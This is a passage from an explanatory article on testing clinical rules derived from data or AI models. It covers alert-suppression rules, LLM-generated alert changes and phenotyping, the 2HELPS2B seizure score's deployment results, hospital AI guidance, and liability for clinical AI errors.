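The researchers kept a rule only if it passed several statistical filters. One filter required that staff had rejected more than 98% of the alerts the rule would silence. This left 1,727 rules. The hospital had already made changes that wholly or partly matched 76 of them, including the one for the postpartum ward, and clinicians judged another 20 to be correct. So fewer than 6% of the 1,727 rules turned out to be helpful.

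Those 96 rules would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. Two kinds of alert made up 92% of those removed. One reminds staff to record that a patient has reached their bed, and the other warns that nobody has finished reviewing the patient's home medicines.

One of the rejected rules would have silenced an alert telling staff to assess a patient with suicidal thoughts immediately. It applied to staff logged in under a psychiatric consultation department, who hardly ever accepted the alert. A clinician replied that the choice of department at login has nothing to do with whether the patient needs the assessment, and suggested retraining the staff. The models had learned what staff do, so a rule that copied them would have made a dangerous habit permanent.

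This study compared the rules with staff's past responses, the hospital's change log and clinicians' opinions. It did not report how often the rules agreed with the models they came from, or whether patients were better off. The 9.3% figure was calculated from old records, whereas Vanderbilt's earlier manual review programme, Clickbusters, removed about 70,000 alerts a week, a 15% reduction.

The same group had already tried an LLM. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the written logic of seven alerts and proposed 36 changes. Five experts rated these alongside 29 changes that clinicians had proposed, without knowing which were which. Scores ran from 1 to 5:

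| | ChatGPT | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Acceptable without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |

ChatGPT wrote nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions, but only two of its 36 suggestions scored 3 or more for being acceptable as written. One suggestion included "etanerfigut", a drug that doesn't exist. Others were sensible but hard to put into practice. For example, excluding patients on "immunosuppressive therapy" requires someone to list every drug and code that counts.

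The experts may have guessed which suggestions came from ChatGPT, because these were more than twice as long on average. The study compares model-written changes only with clinicians' opinions. A current LLM would probably do better. A 2024 follow-up, *Why do users override alerts?*, used an LLM to summarise the comments staff leave when they override an alert. Those comments could help to show whether staff override an alert because it is useless or out of bad habit, which the acceptance rate alone can't show.

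### Rules that pick out patients

Hospitals also use rules to search their records for everyone with a particular condition, for example to recruit patients for a trial. Researchers call these rules computable phenotypes and usually check them by chart review, in which clinicians read the full records and decide who has the condition.

*A Rubric-Guided Large Language Model Solution for Opioid Use Disorder Computable Phenotyping* (2026) tested a model-derived rule on patients at UF Health in Florida. The open LLM gpt-oss-120b read each record and marked 18 signs of opioid addiction as met or not met. A logistic regression then combined the 18 answers into a probability. The study compared the results with physicians' chart reviews, which served as the reference standard.

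The researchers also had an LLM judge patients without the 18 questions. They therefore had the LLM's judgments, a simple formula and physicians' labels, and could have measured fidelity just by counting how often the formula and the LLM agreed. A hospital that used the formula would still need an LLM to answer the 18 questions.

Other studies have LLMs write the rules:

- Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, asked two frontier LLMs to turn existing definitions of five conditions into database queries. The LLMs captured the general logic from structured text but did much worse when they had only a diagram. The researchers found seven kinds of error and blamed the documentation more than the models.
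- *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (2025) had LLMs write rules for finding patients whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment, then refine them using a small set of patients whom experts had labelled. The researchers concluded that this takes fewer labelled patients than training a model usually does.
- *SHREC* (2025) reports that LLMs struggle to write whole queries but are good at sorting medical terms. In one earlier test, GPT-4o identified antibiotics in raw hospital data without a mistake.

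These studies, like the Alfred Health study of triage rules, compare the rules with experts' work, not with the LLM's own judgment of each patient. Based on Yan and colleagues' result, a hospital that wants an LLM to code a distilled flowchart should first write the flowchart out as text, and then check the code.

Chart review can be misleading if clinicians read only the records that a rule flags. *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms* (2026) reports on a simple rule for acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The rule, which was not derived from a model, flags anyone whose lipase, a digestive enzyme, is more than three times the upper limit of normal. Compared with chart review, 96.8% of the cases it flagged were real, but it caught only 49.7% of the real cases. A study that reviewed only flagged records would have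 reported the 96.8% without finding that the rule missed about half of the real cases.

Studies often don't measure how many cases a rule misses. *When algorithms infer gender* reviewed 20 studies of rules that infer patients' gender identity from their records, and 11 measured only the share of flagged patients who were flagged correctly. Testing a triage rule this way would count false alarms but not missed emergencies.

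Hospitals also need accuracy figures for whole patients, because scores on single notes can be higher. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* tested hand-written text rules and GPT-4 against experts' labels on the records of 584 patients with Crohn's disease. GPT-4 did about as well as the rules or better. For disease behaviour, F₁ scores were at least 0.90 on single notes but as low as 0.66 for whole patients, whose records contain many notes.

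Because chart review is slow, some researchers have LLMs do it. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* tested four LLMs on ten diseases. Depending on the model and prompt, they recognised 78% to 98% of true cases and correctly rejected 48% to 98% of false ones. Using LLMs this way would be particularly risky when testing a distilled rule, because if the teacher or a closely related model also reviews the charts, the hospital would be reporting the rule's fidelity to the teacher as accuracy.

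### 2HELPS2B: a seizure score with no teacher

The 2HELPS2B score has gone through more of the testing sequence than any of these rules. An optimisation algorithm, RiskSLIM, derived it from patient data. The score estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures from their history and the first hour of an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Many of these seizures cause no visible convulsions, so staff can't detect them without an EEG.

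A patient scores one point for each of the following:

- an earlier seizure
- isolated spikes or sharp waves on the EEG
- certain repeating patterns that are confined to one side of the brain or occur independently on both
- extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns
- most kinds of repeating pattern at more than two per second

Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be short seizures add two points. The total determines how long staff should keep recording.

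Struck and colleagues published the score in 2017 and validated it at several hospitals in 2020. Other researchers have since tested it on patients with brain injuries and on routine EEGs from intensive care (*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*).

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, then measured what happened when doctors used it. From January 2025, specialists at three Texas campuses added the score and the recommended recording time to their EEG reports. The table gives the average recording times for low-risk patients, 45 before the change and 101 after it:

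| Score | Recommended | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours |

The paper reports a 22.5% reduction. This matches the fall from the highest monthly average before the change, 28.0 hours in December, to the lowest after it, 21.7 hours in February. Across all the low-risk patients in the table, the average fell by about 15%, from 26.6 hours to 22.6. But fewer of the later patients had a score of 0, and with the same mix of scores as before, the fall would have been about 21%. There was no control group, so something other than the change may have caused part of the fall.

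Doctors also followed the recommendation only loosely. Patients with a score of 0 still had 16 hours of EEG, not the recommended one. Many of the longest recordings were of patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and Valaparla and colleagues suggest that their doctors may have wanted the EEG in order to judge the chances of recovery. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a 2026 study at several hospitals, concluded that its findings don't justify using the score itself to guide decisions about recovery or death.

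None of the 101 low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, and the 18 patients who did have one all scored above 2. But finding no seizures in 101 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Once staff stopped recording, they could notice only visible seizures, so shorter monitoring may have missed some seizures in patients with low-risk scores.

This study compared a rule with two outcomes, seizures and recording time, but it wasn't designed to show whether patients did better, which can be a separate question. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures, but about the same number of patients died within six months in each group.

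### Guidance on local testing

In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on using AI. They asked hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias and to keep monitoring the tools' quality after launch.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, has similar policies. According to Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care*, the AMA wants independent third parties, not developers, to judge whether a tool's explanations are good enough. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* calls for oversight proportional to a tool's potential harm, and for monitoring of its safety and accuracy throughout its life.

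None of these policies appears to set a minimum number of emergencies or to mention fidelity. In June 2026, the AMA said it would work with regulators, developers and medical societies to establish standards for validating decision support, so doctors can't yet rely on a common standard. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) points out that no national policy governs AI outside the FDA's device rules. Such AI could include a distilled checklist for non-urgent decisions.

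Local testing matters most when a hospital buys a rule from someone else. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI in academic medical centres, describes a common pattern in which hospitals launch a tool based on the vendor's accuracy figures and learn only from patients' outcomes that the tool is less accurate locally. A hospital that distils its own rule avoids this problem but has no vendor's test to start from.

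### Who answers for errors?

If a distilled rule sends a stroke patient to the waiting room, the company behind the teacher model, the engineers who fitted the rule, the hospital that installed it and the nurse who followed it could all have contributed to the error. In an October 2026 issue brief, the AMA divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians can't be the last barrier between AI and patients when much of a tool's design and use is beyond their control.

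The brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays if a patient sues (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Contracts have already decided at least one case. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

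In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. It wants institutions to be responsible for harmful errors caused by products they require staff to use. The AMA represents doctors, and its position isn't law. It is unclear whether a printed checklist would count as an AI product, or how the policy would treat the nurses who would follow a triage rule.

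Under the AMA's approach, a hospital that distilled its own rule and made staff use it would probably carry most of the responsibility, because it would be both the developer and the institution. The company that sold access to the teacher model could argue that it never offered the model for triage and did not help choose the rule's ten items.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI tools, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify from outside. A hospital could not easily make that argument about its own ten-item checklist, because its staff can read every item and it has the records needed to test them.
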